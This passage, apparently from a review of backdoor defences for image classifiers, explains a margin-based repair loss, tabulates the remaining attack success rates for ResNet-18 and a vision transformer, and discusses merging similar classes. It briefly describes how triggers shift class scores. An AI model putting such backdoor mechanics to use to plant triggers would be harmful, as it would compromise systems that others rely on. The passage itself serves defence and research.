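where $z_j$ is the network's score for class $j$. This loss disappears once the target's score is at least $m_1$ below the highest other score. The usual setting is 3, which makes the leading class about 20 times as probable as the target. Afterwards, the method removes the features whose connections to the target class changed most, and retrains the network briefly to restore accuracy on that class.

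The repair has to change the model more when the classes are similar. Suppose a cat image has scores of 8 for cat, 7 for dog and 1 for truck. If truck is the target, the gap between the cat and target scores is already 7, so the loss is zero. If dog is the target, the gap is only 1, so the loss is 2. A trigger that adds 2 points to the dog score would make the model classify this image as a dog before the repair, but not once the gap has reached 3.

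Yang and colleagues varied the required gap under conditions in which ordinary retraining barely weakened the backdoor. The table gives the remaining ASR.

| Required gap | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary retraining) | 92.7% | 93.1% |
| 1 | 69.6% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 42.8% | 21.4% |
| 5 | 36.0% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 3.4% |

This is the most direct evidence that separation itself weakens a backdoor, because the researchers changed the gap and kept the rest of the method the same. But a larger gap does not always mean more protection. For example, doubling every score would double both the gaps and the trigger's effect.

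Across nine attacks on CIFAR-10, the full method reduced the average ASR from 96.8 to 0.5 percent and lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. The method assumes a single target class, so these results may not extend to multi-target backdoors.

Both papers report their main results by attack and dataset rather than by class pair, so they don't show whether a cat-to-dog backdoor is harder to remove than a cat-to-truck one, or whether removing it reduces accuracy on cats and dogs more. One could test this by planting each backdoor in a separate network at the same strength, repairing both networks, and reporting the ASR and per-class accuracy.

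### Would merging similar classes help?

If two classes are too alike to separate, a designer could merge them. None of these four papers tests this. Tran and colleagues came closest with their "pets" experiment, but they did not measure how easily a small pattern could move images into or out of the combined class.

Merging cat and dog into a single pet class would remove the weak boundary between them, but without retraining it could not make the combined class harder to reach from other classes. Any pattern that makes the network classify frogs as cats would also make it classify them as pets. The distance from frog to pet can therefore be no greater than the distance from frog to cat or from frog to dog, whichever is shorter. Tao and colleagues measured these distances as 46 and 53 on CIFAR-10.

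Merging two classes could also do little to protect the network as a whole. Frog and bird, and ship and airplane, are almost as close as cat and dog, so an attacker would still find an easy pair after cat and dog were merged. Merging would help more when one pair is much closer than all the others, as may be true of the two signs that differ only in an arrow. But a car may need the arrow's direction to drive correctly, and a network that merged the two signs could not provide it.
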